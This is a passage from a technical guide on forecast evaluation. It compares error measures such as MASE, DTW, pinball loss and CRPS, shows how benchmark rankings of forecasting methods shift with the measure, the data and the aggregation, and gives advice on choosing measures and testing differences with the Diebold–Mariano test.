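None of these forecasts describes what the forecaster knows. The hump has the right total but shows a long, low rise that cannot happen. The zero forecast omits an event that is certain. The spike has the right shape and height but gives a single time for the event, which is wrong two times in three, and the DTW distance does not penalize this error. Someone sizing a power line needs the height and should prefer the spike, while someone buying fuel for all five steps needs only the total and can use the hump or the spike. Limiting DTW to a window of one step would at least make the distance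 depend on the forecast time. The spike at step 3 would still have a distance of 0, but a spike at step 2 would have an average distance of 6.67, because it would be two steps off whenever the real one came at step 4.

### When "always zero" wins

In an intermittent series, zero is often the most likely value at every step, as in the spike example. *Forecasting Performance Evaluation and Reporting*, a book chapter, gives Steve Morlidge's rule for this. If at least half the periods are zero, forecasting zero every time gives the lowest average absolute error, however large the other values are. (Strictly, this holds among constant forecasts. Someone who could tell which months will have sales would do better.)

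*Error measures* illustrates the problem with three products whose daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for customers who arrive at random. The table gives the expected errors from forecasting zero and from forecasting the true mean.

| Mean daily sales | MAE of zero | MAE of true mean | MSE of zero | MSE of true mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.0525 | 0.0500 |
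| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.444 | 0.390 | 0.300 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.659 | 0.960 | 0.600 |

The zero forecast has the lower MAE, and therefore the lower MASE, for all three products. A shop that chose its forecasting method by either measure would stock none of them, even though the third sells 18 units in an average month.

Software can make this hard to notice. When a user selects the MASE, AutoGluon puts the median forecast in the output column named "mean", so a slow-selling product can show a mean of zero. Its manual suggests unscaled measures, including the MAE and the WAPE, for sparse data because scaled ones suit it poorly. This avoids dividing by a tiny scale, but the median is still the best forecast under both measures, so a forecast of zero can still score best.

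The simplest of several proposed fixes is to square the errors. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend this for intermittent series, and the M5 competition, which used Walmart's sales data, scored its single-value forecasts with the RMSSE (*Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations*, 2022). In the table, the true mean has a lower MSE than the zero forecast for every product. For the slowest-selling product, though, the zero forecast's MSE is only 5% higher, and there is a 25% chance that the product sells nothing during a four-week test, which would make zero a perfect forecast. Kolassa (2016), in *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, advises anyone who has to report the MAE or the MASE to report bias as well. The zero forecast would fail that check because its mean error equals the average sales.

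Another way is to score the running total of the errors, since stock left over today can serve tomorrow's customers. "Periods in stock" treats the forecast as a delivery at each step, subtracts sales from the running stock, and adds up the resulting stock or shortage over all steps. For the uncertain spike, the zero forecast is off by 30 unit-steps on average, while the hump and the spike at step 3 are each off by only 6.67. Surpluses and shortages cancel in this sum, so if the real spike falls at step 3, the hump scores a perfect 0 even though it has 3.33 units too many at step 2 and 3.33 too few at step 3.

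*Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) proposes comparing forecasts with the mean of the process that generates the sales, instead of with the sales. This works well in simulations, where the mean is known. With real sales, one has to estimate the mean first, and that estimate is itself a forecast.

Forecasts can also be judged by their effect on stock instead of by their errors. Teunter and Duncan (2006), in *Forecasting intermittent demand*, used a large Royal Air Force dataset to compare each method's target service level with the level it achieved. Croston's method, which forecasts order size and the time between orders separately, did clearly better than the traditional methods on this test, as did bootstrapping. Boylan and Syntetos (2006), in *Accuracy and accuracy-implication metrics for intermittent demand*, consider both error and stock measures important,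 and add that the right error measure depends on the firm's stock rules.

### Forecasting the whole distribution

The most thorough answer is to forecast the whole distribution instead of a single number. Kolassa's 2016 talk compares two distributions of daily sales, a Poisson and a negative binomial, which both have a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0. The best forecast under squared error is therefore 0.4 for both, and under absolute error it is 0 for both. But sales of more than 3 units are 34 times as likely under the negative binomial. To cover demand on 99% of days, a shop needs 2 units under the Poisson and 5 under the negative binomial.

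The 2 and the 5 are quantiles, and the pinball loss is the measure that makes a quantile the best forecast. For the quantile at level $q$, the loss is $q(y-x)$ when the outcome $y$ is above the forecast $x$, and $(1-q)(x-y)$ when it is below. At $q = 0.99$, a forecast that is one unit too low has 99 times the loss of one that is one unit too high. At $q = 0.5$, the loss is half the absolute error, so the best forecast is again the median.

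One track of the M5 competition scored quantile forecasts with a scaled version of this loss. *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* (Kolassa, 2021) tested simple methods on the same track. For single products in single stores, using the quantiles of past sales on the same weekday gave a scaled loss of 0.310, against 0.360 for a fitted Poisson distribution. This was competitive with the top 50 entries. These forecasts did much worse on sales totals for whole stores or regions.

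Kolassa doubts that better scores at this level save much money, because shops order in packs. If a product sells 3 units a week, a forecast of 4 is better than a forecast of 6, but a shop with empty shelves and packs of 8 will order one pack either way. Only 168 of 929 products at one European retailer came in packs of one, and 381 came in cartons of 12.

### What the lowest squared error costs

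Squared error avoids the zero forecast, but it also favours forecasts as smooth as the hump. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026) studied the drawbacks of this smoothness in *Expectations vs. Realities*. They call a set of forecasts realistic if its values are distributed like the actual values at the same horizon. The Wasserstein distance measures the mismatch. It is calculated by sorting the forecasts from many test windows, sorting the actual values, and averaging the absolute differences between the two lists. A lower distance means the forecasts are more realistic.

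Their theorem is that if the past does not fully determine the future, no method that gives one fixed forecast for each past can both minimize squared error and match the distribution of actual values. The proof splits the variance of the actual values into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)] ,$$

where $X$ is the known past. The first part is the variance of the best forecasts, which are the means given the past. The second is the uncertainty that remains, so whenever it is above zero, the best forecasts vary less than reality does. Its share of the total is the "conditional uncertainty gap". With a gap of 0.87, which they measured 200 steps ahead in one simulated system, the best forecasts have only 36% of the standard deviation of the actual values. In the spike example the gap is 1 at each middle step, because the past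 contains no clue about the timing, and the hump never varies.

A forecaster can restore the variation by drawing one possible future at random, but this doubles the expected squared error, even if the forecaster knows the true distribution. In the spike table, the MSE is 13.3 for the hump and 26.7 for the spike.

People choosing between imperfect models benefit from knowing how much realism they can gain by accepting a small loss of accuracy. Green and colleagues tested this on nine public datasets covering electricity, traffic, weather, air quality and exchange rates. They took seven series from each dataset and 200 horizons, which makes 12,600 comparisons. The models were linear models, small neural networks, decision trees, and generative networks that can produce either a mean or a random sample. In each comparison, they found the model with the lowest MSE, then looked for a more realistic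 one whose MSE was at most 5% higher.

The median gain in realism was 17.3%, but the percentage gain exceeded the percentage loss of accuracy in only 30.6% of comparisons. These figures cannot describe the same set of comparisons, because with a median gain of 17.3% and a loss of at most 5%, the gain would exceed the loss in more than half of them. The 17.3% probably covers only the comparisons in which a near-tied alternative existed. On one traffic dataset, PEMS08, the median gain was 27.7%, but the gain exceeded the loss in only 13.2% of comparisons. The gains are also the best available on the test windows themselves, so someone choosing a model on earlier data would probably get less.

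Two further tests support the general finding. The first used a larger pool of candidates, including several modern neural networks, which gave more near-ties to choose from. The median gain was between 9% and 17% depending on the dataset, and the gain exceeded 5% in at least two thirds of the comparisons on each. The second used Chronos, an Amazon foundation model, at horizons up to 50 steps. The swap was worthwhile in 32% of comparisons on exchange rates and 92% on Beijing air quality.

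How a model produces multi-step forecasts explained much of its ranking. Models that forecast all steps at once had the lowest MSE in about four fifths of the comparisons. Models that feed each forecast back in as input for the next step were the most realistic in about two fifths, and random samples from the generative networks were the most realistic in about half.

The size of the gain depends on how realism is measured. When Green and colleagues used the DTW distance instead, the median gain fell to 7% and the swap was worthwhile in 10% of comparisons, partly because DTW follows pointwise error more closely. The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, ignores order, so forecasts with the right spread get a perfect score even if every high forecast comes at the wrong time. Green and colleagues therefore keep the MSE as the main criterion and use realism only to choose among models whose MSE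 is within a set tolerance of the lowest. The tolerance should be close to zero where small errors matter a lot, and can be wider for stress tests or planning scenarios, which need forecasts that vary as much as real outcomes do.

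## How far rankings change with the measure

The best single forecast depends on the measure, but we can't tell from that how much a published ranking would have changed if the testers had picked another measure. Two benchmarks with different winners usually differ in other ways too, such as the data, whether the forecasts are for totals or single series, and how the scores are averaged. To isolate the effect of the measure, we need cases where the forecasts stay the same and only one of these things changes.

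### One benchmark, three ways of combining

*SPINEX-TimeSeries* uses the same four measures as the running example: MASE, directional accuracy, DTW distance and a quantity labelled MAD. It compares SPINEX, which forecasts from past stretches that resemble the latest one, with 18 other methods. The paper dates from 2024 and most of the methods are older, so its results are more useful for showing how rankings depend on the measure than for showing which method is best. The synthetic series are lines, waves, steps, random walks and similar curves with added noise.

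The benchmark combines its results in three ways:

1. Rank the methods on every series by each measure, then average the ranks.
2. Average each measure over all series, rescale the averages so that the best method gets 0 and the worst gets 1, then average the four numbers.
3. Average each measure over all series, rank the methods on each average, then average the four ranks.

The table shows six of the 19 methods. SARIMA is the seasonal version of ARIMA, Prophet is forecasting software from Meta, and Holt-Winters is exponential smoothing with a trend and a season.

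| Method | Mean MASE | Average MASE rank | Place by rule 1 | Place by rule 2 | Place by rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | 2,625.3 | 7.89 | 1 | 19 | 18 |
| Prophet | 58.9 | 7.43 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Holt-Winters | 46.6 | 7.98 | 3 | 18 | 15 |
| Theta | 82.5 | 7.52 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| SPINEX | 45.7 | 10.30 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Croston | 88.0 | 7.85 | 7 | 9 | 5 |

SARIMA comes first by rule 1 and last by rule 2. Its mean MASE is by far the worst of the 19 methods, yet its average MASE rank is the fourth best, so its forecasts must have been far off on a few series and good on most. SPINEX has the lowest mean MASE but only the 16th-best average rank, which suggests that it was rarely among the most accurate methods and rarely failed badly.

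Rule 2 is meant to weigh four measures equally, but SARIMA's failures leave MASE with little effect on the other methods' scores. Because SARIMA's mean MASE of 2,625 is scaled to 1, the other 18 methods all lie between 0 and 0.058. The neural network in the test has a mean MASE more than four times that of SPINEX, yet this adds only 0.014 to its overall score, whereas getting no direction right adds 0.25.

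SPINEX has the best mean score on all four measures. By average rank, however, the best method differs for each measure: SPINEX for directional accuracy, SARIMA for DTW, Prophet for MASE, and random forest, tied with a closely related method, for MAD.

All of these MASEs are very large, and long horizons probably explain much of that. Some of the series have 5,000 points. If a series rises by the same amount at every step, a forecast that repeats the last value for $H$ steps has a MASE of $(H+1)/2$, which is 50.5 for 100 steps.

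The results on real data are less useful for this purpose because the average ranks in that table go as high as 33.6, which is impossible with 19 methods.

### Nine methods with the same score

Nine of the 19 methods have a directional accuracy of 0.000 on the synthetic data, and all nine have a MAD of 0.101. They are Croston's method, exponential smoothing, a moving average, nearest neighbours and five methods based on decision trees. Their mean MASEs differ only slightly, from 88.0 to 89.4.

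Flat forecasts would produce all of this. The benchmark's formula for directional accuracy multiplies the change in the forecast by the change in the actual value and counts the step as right if the product is above zero. A flat forecast never changes, so the product is always zero. (The SPINEX program also contains a second version, which counts two zero changes as a match. Under that version, flat forecasts would have scored above zero on any real series with repeated values. They score 0.000 on the real data too, so the tables probably come from the printed formula.)

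Croston's method gives a flat forecast by design, and so does exponential smoothing without a trend or season. The other seven flat forecasts are harder to explain, since decision trees can forecast curves if they receive recent values as input. I suspect these methods received only the time index. Every future time would then fall after the last split in each tree, so the tree would return one constant. Nearest neighbours would average the last few known values, as a moving average does. This would explain why the benchmark's nearest-neighbour and moving-average scores are identical to three decimals on all four measures, on both the synthetic and the real data.

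The identical MADs are stranger, because the printed formula for MAD is the mean absolute error, and flat forecasts at different levels have different mean absolute errors, as their MASEs confirm. The average ranks also conflict with the formula. MASE and MAE always rank methods identically on a single series, so their average ranks must match, but Croston's average rank is 7.85 on MASE and 5.36 on MAD, and SARIMA's is 7.89 on MASE and 9.25 on MAD. The program must therefore have computed something else, most likely the deviation of the errors from their own center, which is the same for every constant forecast. This is an inference from the published numbers, which don't show whether that center was the mean or the median.

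The nine flat forecasts therefore come last on directional accuracy and have the nine best average ranks on MAD, between 5.29 and 5.47. This is partly due to how ties are ranked. Rule 3 gives all nine the best of the places they occupy, which is 7th on MAD and 11th on directional accuracy. Rank tests usually give tied methods the average of the places they occupy, which here would be 11th on MAD and 15th on directional accuracy. That convention would move Holt-Winters from 15th overall to 8th without changing any score.

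### When RMSE and MAPE disagree

Newer benchmarks contain clearer cases of model rankings changing with the measure. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects fresh data continuously and scores each forecast only once the outcome has arrived, so no model can have seen the test data in training. Its main results, for June 2026, cover eight foundation models and four classical methods on ten datasets.

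One dataset is the water level at a tide station in San Francisco, measured every six minutes and forecast six hours ahead. The foundation model Sundial ranks 2nd of the 12 by RMSE and 7th by MAPE. Toto ranks 7th by RMSE and 2nd by MAPE.

Percentage error is a poor measure for the water level, which regularly passes close to zero. In a sample of 240 readings, the level ranged from −0.04 to 1.84. The seasonal naive forecast has a MAPE of 186%. Wen and colleagues write that they report MAPE only for series that stay away from zero, but the table includes it for this series.

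The second cause is that the benchmark computes RMSE from the mean of each model's forecast distribution and MAPE from the median. That is sensible, but it means a model with a good median and a bad mean can do well on MAPE and badly on RMSE. This seems to be Toto's problem. On hourly bitcoin prices, Toto's RMSE is 1,162 and Chronos-2's is 484, though their MAPEs are 1.1% and 1.0%. A few extreme values in Toto's distributions probably shift the mean without moving the median.

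The table shows average ranks over the ten datasets for seven of the methods.

| Model | RMSE | MAPE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 3.30 | 3.85 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 4.90 | 7.25 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 4.30 | 7.05 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 4.70 | 3.70 | 2.30 |
| Sundial | 6.40 | 6.45 | 3.15 |
| Toto | 10.70 | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| Seasonal naive | 9.00 | 10.35 | 10.00 |

The rank correlation between the RMSE and MAPE rankings of all 12 methods is 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Without Toto it is 0.93, so that one model accounts for most of the disagreement.

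The last column is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of a whole forecast distribution. The ranking appears to change sharply on this measure, with TimesFM 2.5 falling from 1st to 9th and Toto climbing from last to 2nd. Wen and colleagues conclude that live data changes the established rankings, because three fixed benchmarks (GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME) all rank Chronos-2 first on distribution forecasts, followed by TiRex and TimesFM 2.5.

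I doubt that conclusion, because the CRPS values don't look comparable across models. For a method that forecasts a single value, the CRPS equals the absolute error, and for a good distribution it is usually a bit smaller than the absolute error of the median. On bitcoin, Moirai 2.0 has a MAPE of 0.8% and a CRPS of 0.008, which fits if the CRPS is also relative to the price. Chronos-2 has a MAPE of 1.0% but a CRPS of 0.112, which on the same scale would require implausibly wide distributions. Five of the 12 methods have a CRPS about the same size as their relative error on this dataset, while for the other seven, including all the classical methods, it is roughly seven to fourteen times as large. The simplest explanation is that the benchmark scaled the two groups differently, in which case the CRPS column mostly shows which group a model belongs to.

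Wen and colleagues' follow-up fits this suspicion. In CRPS rankings for the next four weeks, the lead alternates among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM 2.5 and TabPFN-TS, three of which are in the group with the inflated scores in June. The new order looks much like that of the fixed benchmarks. It also resembles Qiao and colleagues' MASE ranking on TIME, which had Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and TiRex in the top three places. For these leading models, the choice between MASE and CRPS seems to matter little.

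### Shape measures and squared errors

The BITS benchmark by Yan and colleagues tests whether a shape measure, DTW, changes the ranking of forecasting models. Its main comparison covers 16 neural networks built for irregular series. TiWeaver and ASTGI have the best average ranks by MSE, while TFMixer ranks first by DTW. The winner changes even though every network was trained to minimize MSE rather than DTW. The same three networks still do best overall.

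DTW and MSE ranked the five networks in Weerasekara and Wickramanayake's comparison, discussed earlier, in exactly the same order. Two comparisons are not much evidence, but they suggest that DTW changes rankings less than the running example would lead us to expect. Real models rarely differ as cleanly as a flat forecast and a late one. Most make some error of every kind, and a model with large pointwise errors tends to get the shape wrong too.

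Yan and colleagues also define directional accuracy as one of 13 measures but publish no scores for it, so it is unclear whether this measure would rank their networks differently.

The choice between squared and absolute error matters even less. On the Human Activity, USHCN, CESNET, FNSPID and Seabirds datasets, the network with the lowest MSE also has the lowest MAE. On three others, a different network has the lowest MAE, usually by a small margin. On air-quality data, for example, ASTGI's MSE is 4% below TiWeaver's, but its MAE is 4% above. On hospital records from the PhysioNet collection, tPatchGNN's MSE is 16% below TFMixer's, but its MAE is 2% above.

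Rankings change far more with the dataset than with the measure. tPatchGNN has the lowest MSE of the 16 models on PhysioNet but ranks 15th by MSE on USHCN, a collection of American climate records.

### A baseline that came second and twenty-third

In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) tested what changes the ranking of forecasting methods. They used data from their employer, Field Nation, which runs a marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site work. Each series is one business customer's monthly spending from January 2021 to July 2026. Of 5,779 customers, 1,887 had enough history for a test. Islam and Mohammed forecast each series six months ahead from up to eight origins, which gave 11,516 combinations of customer and origin, and compared 24 methods plus a plain seasonal naive forecast.

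The company's existing method takes the value from the same month last year and adjusts it for recent growth. It ranked 2nd of 19 methods on the marketplace total, where no method was significantly better, but 23rd of 25 on individual customers, where 19 were significantly better.

The ranking on the total also leaves out six methods, most of which need many series to train on. It uses 22 origins instead of eight and averages the WAPE instead of the RMSSE. Any of these differences could have caused the fall, so Islam and Mohammed repeated both rankings with the same 19 methods and the same eight origins. The company's method again came 2nd on the total, and it came 17th on customers. When they ranked the total by RMSSE instead of WAPE, the method moved up from 2nd to 1st. Using the same measure for both rankings widens the gap, so the error measure can't explain the fall.

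Customer weighting and forecast horizon explain little of the difference between the rankings. A total gives big customers more weight, while the ranking on customers counts each one equally. But weighting each customer by its average spending moved the company's method only from 23rd to 20th of 25. Changing to a twelve-month horizon also made almost no difference, and the rankings before and after the change had a rank correlation of 0.98.

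The remaining factor is the level of aggregation. The ups and downs of individual customers largely cancel out in the total, which moves by 7% of its average level in a typical month, compared with 32% for the median customer. Last year's pattern is a good guide to the smooth seasonal total, but it is mostly noise for a single customer, who may have had one large project last March.

To see where the change happens, Islam and Mohammed sorted all the customers into groups by size, added up each group's spending, and ranked the 19 methods on the group totals. A series counts as smooth if spending occurs in most months and varies little across those months.

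| Groups | Customers per group | Place by median WAPE | Place by mean RMSSE | Smooth series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 2 | 5 | 100% |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 | 14 | 57% |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 14 | 51% |
| 125 | 46 | 16 | 17 | 50% |
| 625 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 27% |

The company's method never ranks more than three places apart on the two measures, but splitting the total into 625 groups lowers its rank by 12 or 14 places. Most of the drop comes at the first split, when each group still contains more than a thousand customers. If customers are assigned to groups at random, the drop is more gradual (2nd, 6th, 10th, 15th and 16th by WAPE), because every group contains some of the large customers and has a smoother series.

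The method ranks 5th by RMSSE in the first row but ranked 1st in the earlier check. The table uses 23 origins and the check used eight, and with so few forecasts of one series, a method's exact rank on the total is uncertain by several places. Its rank on customers is much more certain. When Islam and Mohammed redrew the set of customers at random 2,000 times, the method ranked 23rd in 1,992 of the draws.

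The amount of data also affects which differences are statistically significant. Islam and Mohammed used the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether two methods differ in average loss. The test had 126 errors per method for the total and 66,068 for customers. With 126 errors, a method can be noticeably better without the test detecting it, so "no method was significantly better" is weak evidence that the company's method is hard to beat. With 66,068, almost any difference is significant. Those errors are also not independent, since one bad month affects thousands of forecasts. As a check, Islam and Mohammed averaged the differences within each calendar month, which left 25 values per comparison, and all 19 methods were still significantly better.

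### The same test on shop sales and tourism

Because one company's data can be unusual, Islam and Mohammed repeated the procedure on monthly Walmart sales from the M5 competition. They compared seven simple methods, including one built like the company's. That method ranked first on the total for all stores and on the ten store totals. It ranked last on the roughly 30,000 series for individual products in each store, where all six others were significantly better. Switching from RMSSE to MASE changed none of these ranks.

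Five foundation models were then added to the comparison. One of them, FlowState, came first on the total and was significantly better than the company-style method, which came second of 12. On single products, the company-style method came last, and damped exponential smoothing came first, slightly ahead of TimesFM and FlowState. The M5 data are public, so the foundation models may have been trained on them, which could have inflated their scores. That could not explain why the company-style method also lost to the simple methods on single products.

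The method's rank worsens as Walmart's data are broken down from the total to single products. It ranks 1st on the total, the three states and the ten stores, 4th on the product categories and departments within stores, and last on single products.

If the cause is noise cancelling out, the effect should be weaker when the individual series are already smooth, as they are in the Australian monthly tourism data, which has 304 series for regions and purposes of travel. The method again ranked first of seven on the national total and last on the individual series, where only one of the six others was significantly better. Islam and Mohammed checked whether the smaller number of series was responsible by drawing subsets of 304 series from the Walmart data. In every subset, three to six of the six competitors remained significantly better, so the difference seems to come from the smoothness of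 the data.

The type of series also affects which method ranks first. Among the marketplace customers, neural networks trained on all customers together had the lowest RMSSE on smooth, erratic and lumpy (both rare and variable) spending. IMAPA, which was designed for intermittent series, was the best method on intermittent spending but ranked only 5th overall.

### Scoring intervals instead of single values

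Islam and Mohammed made a bigger change to the measure by scoring prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the actual value 80% or 95% of the time. They built every method's intervals the same way, from the size of that method's earlier errors. The score is the width of the interval plus a penalty whenever the actual value falls outside it.

On the marketplace data, the rank correlation between accuracy and interval quality was only 0.39 over the 25 methods. It was 0.61 for smooth spending, 0.55 for erratic, 0.31 for lumpy and 0.02 for intermittent. The most accurate method came 11th for intervals, and some methods moved by 16 places. These would be the largest ranking changes from a measure in the study, but they did not carry over to the Walmart data, where the correlation was 0.89. Islam and Mohammed first suspected that the Walmart test had too few kinds of method to show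 the effect, but the correlation was still 0.89 after they added the five foundation models. They don't claim to know why the marketplace data are different.

The company's 95% intervals contained the actual value 92% of the time on smooth spending, but only about 74% of the time on lumpy and intermittent spending. A similar gap also appeared in the Walmart data, where the intervals contained the actual value 86% of the time on smooth products, 79% on intermittent ones and 68% on lumpy ones.

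### How much RMSSE and MASE disagree

The marketplace study also contains the cleanest comparison of two common measures, because it lists both for all 25 methods on the same 11,516 combinations. I calculate a rank correlation of 0.90 between the rankings by mean RMSSE and mean MASE. The top method changes from the network DeepAR under RMSSE to TimesFM 2.5 under MASE, but the top four methods by MASE score between 0.926 and 0.932, so the lead means little. The same seven methods rank last under both measures, and the company's method moves only from 23rd to 22nd.

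Chronos-Bolt moves the most, rising from 15th by RMSSE to 9th by MASE. Chronos-2 rises three places, and the methods based on boosted trees rise about five. Classical methods fall instead, with TSB, a relative of Croston's method, and the automatic version of Theta each dropping five places. This fits the explanation suggested earlier for TimesFM-3's results, that foundation models forecast something close to the median and classical methods something close to the mean. Someone choosing between Chronos-Bolt and TSB should therefore first decide whether they want to forecast the mean or the median.

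Computing a measure wrongly can distort a comparison more than choosing the wrong measure. For each customer, the company's software averages the three methods with the best RMSSE at earlier origins. Its mean RMSSE was 0.724, against 0.946 for always using the old method and 0.540 for picking the best single method with hindsight. Islam and Mohammed first calculated that the software was much worse than the old method, because they had divided the combined forecast's RMSE by the seasonal naive forecast's MAE instead of its RMSE, which is larger. This mistake makes the old method look better when the seasonal naive forecast's RMSE is at least about 1.3 times its MAE. The ratio is close to that for normally distributed errors and higher for spiky spending.

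The table shows some of the larger ranking changes in these studies. Each row gives one method's rankings when only the item in the second column changes.

| Method | What changed | Place before | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | Rule for combining the scores | 1st of 19 | 19th of 19 |
| Field Nation's method | Marketplace total to single customers | 2nd of 19 | 17th of 19 |
| tPatchGNN | PhysioNet to USHCN data | 1st of 16 | 15th of 16 |
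| Toto | RMSE to MAPE | 12th of 12 | 5th of 12 |
| Chronos-Bolt | RMSSE to MASE | 15th of 25 | 9th of 25 |

I picked these rows because their rank changes are large, so they aren't typical. Even so, changing the measure moved methods' ranks less than changing the data, level or averaging did, and readers can check the causes. Toto's mean and median forecasts differ in quality, and the foundation models and classical methods probably aim at different numbers. The measure can matter much more when it ignores an aspect of the forecast, as the MAD ignores its level. That is how nine flat forecasts got the best MAD ranks in a benchmark where they never predicted a change of direction.

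## Choosing measures, testing differences and reporting them

Because the data, the averaging rule and the measure can each reorder a ranking, a tester who picks them after seeing the scores can usually find a combination that favours a preferred method. A safer order of work is:

1. Write down the decision the forecast serves, and what it costs to miss high, low or late.
2. Pick one main measure that fits the decision, and a second that responds to something the main one ignores.
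3. Fix the seasonal period, test origins, exclusions, averaging rule and statistical test.
4. Check the scoring code on forecasts whose scores are easy to work out.
5. Score the candidates beside the seasonal naive forecast and a few well-built simple methods.
6. Test whether the leader's advantage is larger than chance would produce.

*Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) took step 3 unusually far. It compares three foundation models with two older baselines at forecasting the carbon intensity of electricity, in grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, for nine Nordic power zones. Nicolaysen timestamped the design, the analysis code and the smallest difference the tests could reliably detect before running any foundation model, and kept a dated log of every deviation. Most companies don't need to go that far, since emailing the plan to a colleague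 serves much the same purpose.

### Matching the measure to the decision

| Decision | Main measure | Second measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting stock for one product | Pinball loss at the target service level | Mean error | A shortage and a leftover cost different amounts, and the mean error shows steady over-ordering |
| Adding daily forecasts into a monthly order | RMSSE | Mean error | Means add up and medians generally don't |
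| Taking a trading position | Mean directional value | Directional accuracy minus that of always-up | Profit depends on the size of the move, and a rising market flatters everyone |
| Scheduling staff or a battery around a peak | Errors in peak time and height, with missed peaks counted | MAE | Pointwise errors count a late peak twice, but the MAE catches misses in the other hours |
| Recognizing a pattern whose exact time matters little | DTW distance with a window, divided by the MASE scale | MAE | Warping forgives small delays and may forgive too much |
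| Choosing one method for many equally important series | Geometric mean of MASE ratios to the seasonal naive forecast | Arithmetic mean MASE | Each series gets equal weight, and the arithmetic mean exposes rare disasters |
| Budgeting a total in dollars | MAE in dollars | MASE per series | Large series should dominate, but someone still has to live with the small ones |
| Judging a forecast after correcting its bias | MAD | Mean error at several origins | The MAD describes the remaining spread, and the mean errors show whether the bias is stable |

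The main measure determines the ranking. A bad score on the second measure is a reason to inspect the forecasts rather than average the two scores. For trading, the Pesaran–Timmermann test can then show whether the forecasts contain any information about direction.

### Checks that take minutes

- Multiply the training data, the test data and the forecasts by 100. The MASE and directional accuracy should stay the same, while the DTW distance (without squaring) and the MAD should grow a hundredfold. If the MASE moves, the software probably adds a constant to the scale or replaces a missing scale with 1.
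- Score a flat, a late and a shifted copy of the actual values, like the three forecasts in the running example. The shifted copy should have a MAD of 0, and the flat copy's directional accuracy shows how the software treats ties.
- Score the seasonal naive forecast with the same code on the same test windows, because a MASE of 1 is not its score there.
- List the ten series with the smallest denominators. This would have caught the Danish hydro series at once.
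- Compare the mean, the median and the average rank. If they put different methods first, look at the worst series before choosing among them.

Judging by Nicolaysen's data, it is also worth checking for test values that don't vary or weren't measured. In one zone, the carbon intensity was exactly 24.0 throughout the final test period, so every method but one had an error of 0.000% and the zone's results couldn't be used to rank those methods. In another, 54.5% of the hours had no value, so the software filled them in and the forecasts were scored against the filled values. As planned, Nicolaysen repeated the tests on the six zones without filled hours, where the foundation models' advantage was somewhat larger.

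### Testing over time

The Diebold–Mariano test, from 1995, checks whether one method's lead over another could be luck in a particular stretch of time. Let $L_{1,t}$ and $L_{2,t}$ be the losses of two methods at time $t$, such as their absolute errors. The test takes the average difference and divides it by its standard error:

$$\mathrm{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma_{\bar d}}, \qquad d_t = L_{1,t} - L_{2,t} .$$

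If the methods are equally accurate, the test statistic roughly follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

In the running example, the absolute errors are 1, 1, 7, 1, 1, 3 for the flat forecast and 2, 2, 6, 6, 2, 2 for the late one. The differences are −1, −1, 1, −5, −1 and 1, with a mean of −1 and a variance of 4. If we treat all six as one-step forecasts, the standard error is $\sqrt{4/6} = 0.82$ and the statistic is −1.22. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold's small-sample correction shrinks the statistic to −1.12, and the p-value is 0.31. The flat forecast's MAE is 30% lower, but six steps are far too few to show that it would stay lower over more steps.

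Dividing all the errors by the MASE's scale of 2 halves both the mean difference and its standard error, so the statistic doesn't change. Franses (2015) recommends the MASE for this reason in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*. The test needs losses with a finite mean and variance, and absolute scaled errors have them whenever absolute errors do. Percentage errors and relative errors may not, because their denominators can be close to zero.

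Franses checked this by simulation. Each of two models used one of the two variables that drove a series to forecast it one step ahead 1,000 times. Over 10,000 repetitions, the test statistic followed the normal distribution for squared, absolute and absolute scaled errors. For the other three kinds of error, its distribution was far from normal and changed with the process that generated the data. The simulated values are centred on zero, which is the worst case for percentage errors, so the result is weaker evidence against testing percentage errors on a series that stays well away from zero. The argument also covers only one series with one fixed scale. Across many series, the scales can be close to zero, and then the MASE has the same problem.

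The test also assumes that the average loss difference is stable over time, and a change of regime can violate this assumption. It must also allow for correlated errors. Nicolaysen's forecasts ran 96 hours and started every day, so successive forecasts overlapped by three days. The standard error therefore included correlations between forecasts that started up to three days apart. Nicolaysen also averaged the nine zones' losses at each start time before testing, so that zones that move together were not counted as independent evidence.

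The models were Chronos-2 and two sizes of Timestral, which Mistral released in October 2026. On 361 forecast origins in 2025, all three had a lower percentage error than both baselines, by 0.95 to 1.35 percentage points, with every p-value below 0.0001. On 14 origins after Timestral's release, the leads were 0.73 to 1.33 points, and four of the six comparisons had p-values below 0.05. Nicolaysen still reported all six as "not determined", because the plan required a lead of at least 2.99 points, the smallest that a test on 14 origins would detect 80% of the time.

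The numbers support this caution. For the larger Timestral model against the gradient-boosting baseline, the lead of 1.22 points and the statistic of −17.97 imply a standard error of 0.07 points from fourteen origins, compared with 0.11 from the 361 origins of 2025. The fourteen origins overlap and cover only about four separate 96-hour periods, and a standard error from so little data can be far too small. The threshold was somewhat high because Nicolaysen derived it from the difference between the two baselines, which varies more than the difference between the model and the baseline. Using the 2025 variation of the model's difference would lower the threshold to about 2.3 points, still well above the lead.

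Running many tests creates false positives. With 25 methods there are 300 pairs, and if all the methods were equally good, about 15 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. Holm's adjustment, which Nicolaysen also reported, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on.

### Testing over series

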